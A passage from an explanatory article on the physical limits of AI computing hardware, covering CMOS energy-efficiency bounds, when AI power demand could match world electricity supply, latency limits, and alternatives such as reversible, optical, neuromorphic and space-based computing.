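| Reading one bit from DRAM, the usual type of memory chip | About 5 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as the operation performed on it. A chip can spread this energy over many operations by reusing each number after reading it.

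### The limit for present transistors

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a CMOS chip could use per 4-bit operation:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

The first term is the energy needed to switch *N* transistors, at *Q* each. The second is the energy needed to charge *N* wires of length *L*, where *C* is the capacitance per metre and *V* is the voltage. Leakage current turned out to be negligible.

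| Input | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| *Q* | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| *N* | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| *L* | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Drawing the inputs at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit operations gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

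The paper's arithmetic is correct apart from two errors. It gives Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT* rather than *kT* ln 2. It also lists the most optimistic efficiency for wires as 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but its inputs give ten times that. Neither error affects the central estimate, which comes from the ranges in the table. With every input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving only one of them would at most halve the total.

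*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) puts the rate of improvement at 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts it at roughly that. At this rate, a 207-fold gain would take ln 207/ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 if the limit is one standard deviation lower or higher. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, the central date would be 2043.

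This limit also sets a minimum price for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its $30,000 purchase price. If chips were free and 207 times as efficient, the same work would cost about $15 instead of $33,000, a 2,300-fold reduction. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to the history of computing power per dollar, and the median curve had about 20 orders of magnitude left to rise. Present transistors could deliver only a small part of that increase unless electricity became far cheaper.

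### When AI would need all the world's electricity

World electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of about 3,600 gigawatts, or 121 times the 30 gigawatts that AI chips needed at the end of that year. How long the chips' power demand would take to grow 121-fold depends on which trend continues.

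*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power required by data centres has roughly doubled every year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold by the 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency gives a second estimate, that the power required grows 1.79-fold a year. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and projects that their electricity use will triple by 2030.

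| Growth in AI power use per year | Years to grow 121-fold | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.9 | Late 2032 |
| 1.79-fold | 8.3 | Early 2034 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.8 | Late 2037 |
| 1.25-fold (tripling in five years) | 21.8 | 2047 |

The 30-gigawatt estimate is for every chip running at full power. If average use were half that, the date at 1.79-fold growth would be only 14 months later. AI could not take electricity from every other user, and at this pace it would need a tenth of the world's supply by spring 2030. Shortages of grid connections would probably slow its growth before then.

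Countries can raise the limit set by world electricity generation by building more power plants. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation grew 30% in 2025. But if AI's power use grew 1.79-fold a year, within about 27 years it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A forecast that extends all the trends in computing for another decade should therefore be checked against the energy it would require. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of past trends would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Excluding software gains, their rates imply about 550,000 times as much physical compute. Even if energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, running that much compute would take nearly 160 times the electricity the world now uses. At least one of the hardware trends has to slow well before then.

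### A fast machine in a slow world

Faster computation speeds up only the computing part of a task. Sandberg points out that large mechanical parts respond slowly. If a push travels through a robot arm of length *L* at speed *v*, a round trip takes 2*L*/*v* seconds, or 2*Lf*/*v* cycles of a processor running at *f* cycles a second. For a one-metre steel arm and a 2-gigahertz processor, that is about 800,000 cycles. Doubling the processor's speed doubles the number of cycles but doesn't make the arm respond any sooner.

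Sensors have a similar problem. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures per second catches a thousandth of the light in each, so at high enough frame rates random noise hides the image. A system that decides sooner may also have less information to decide with. Car airbag controllers have 15 to 30 milliseconds to act, and electronics were already fast enough for this in the early 1970s. Later gains in speed mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

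This holds back fast thinking more in robotics, laboratory work and dealings with people than in mathematics or programming. Even software can take a long time to test if its faults appear only when people use it. Sandberg's argument doesn't apply to the number of experiments that can run side by side, so a machine that thinks quickly could still gain a lot by planning many at once.

### Ways around the transistor limit

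Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by not erasing information. Its circuits keep enough data to run each step backwards, and charge and discharge slowly so that most of the energy can return to the power supply. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimate because it would require substantial changes to chip design. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering some of the energy used by simple circuits on a test chip, but the chip is far from being a competitive AI processor.

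Reversible chips would also cost more overall for now, because slower circuits need more silicon to do the same work. Suppose a reversible chip cost as much as an H100, ran at half the speed and used half the energy per operation. Matching one H100 would take two of these chips, which would cost $60,000 plus $1,500 for electricity over five years. The H100 costs $33,000 including electricity over the same period. Reversible chips would become attractive only if hardware were much cheaper relative to power.

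Optical links are the most mature of the alternatives. Data centres have long used optical fibre between racks, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts built into the chip's package. Optical links can carry data over a distance with less energy than electrical wires, but they do not reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

Other researchers want to copy features of the brain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, counting each signal through a connection between neurons as one operation. Most of the 170 AI chips in the comparison fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach it. Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit operations is over 130 times the upper estimate for the brain, so the brain's efficiency is not evidence that more efficient arithmetic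 needs a new kind of device.

The brain's larger advantage is memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's connections store 59 to 590 terabytes where the processing happens, while the largest memory on any of the 170 chips is 288 gigabytes. Dense, cheap memory inside the processor would cut the energy spent moving data, but Olin-Ammentorp presents it as a research opportunity, not a product ready to replace GPUs.

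Computing in space would ease the limit on power but not the limit on transistors. Near the Earth, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Because there is no air or water to carry heat away, it would also need at least one square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, even if both sides radiated perfectly. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, and Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. These are experiments, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre would power more than half a million H100-equivalents.

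If power use grows 1.79-fold a year, even an alternative that cut energy per operation to a tenth would allow only about four more years of exponential growth before power use reached any given limit.

### Which limits come first?

Hardware is far from the absolute physical limits on energy and operations, but close to the limit on delay. Present transistor technology is about ten years from its limits. Money and chip supply are likely to constrain growth sooner, because continued growth would take about 6% of world economic output and nearly all advanced wafers by around 2030.

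Physical limits will matter more once growth in computing power depends on efficiency. If AI's power use could grow only as fast as world electricity demand, which rose 2.8% in 2025, efficiency gains of 40% a year would still let computing power grow 44% a year. Once transistors reached their efficiency limit, that growth would fall to about 3% a year unless a new technology took over. People could still get more work from each operation. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, far more than better chips alone can explain.
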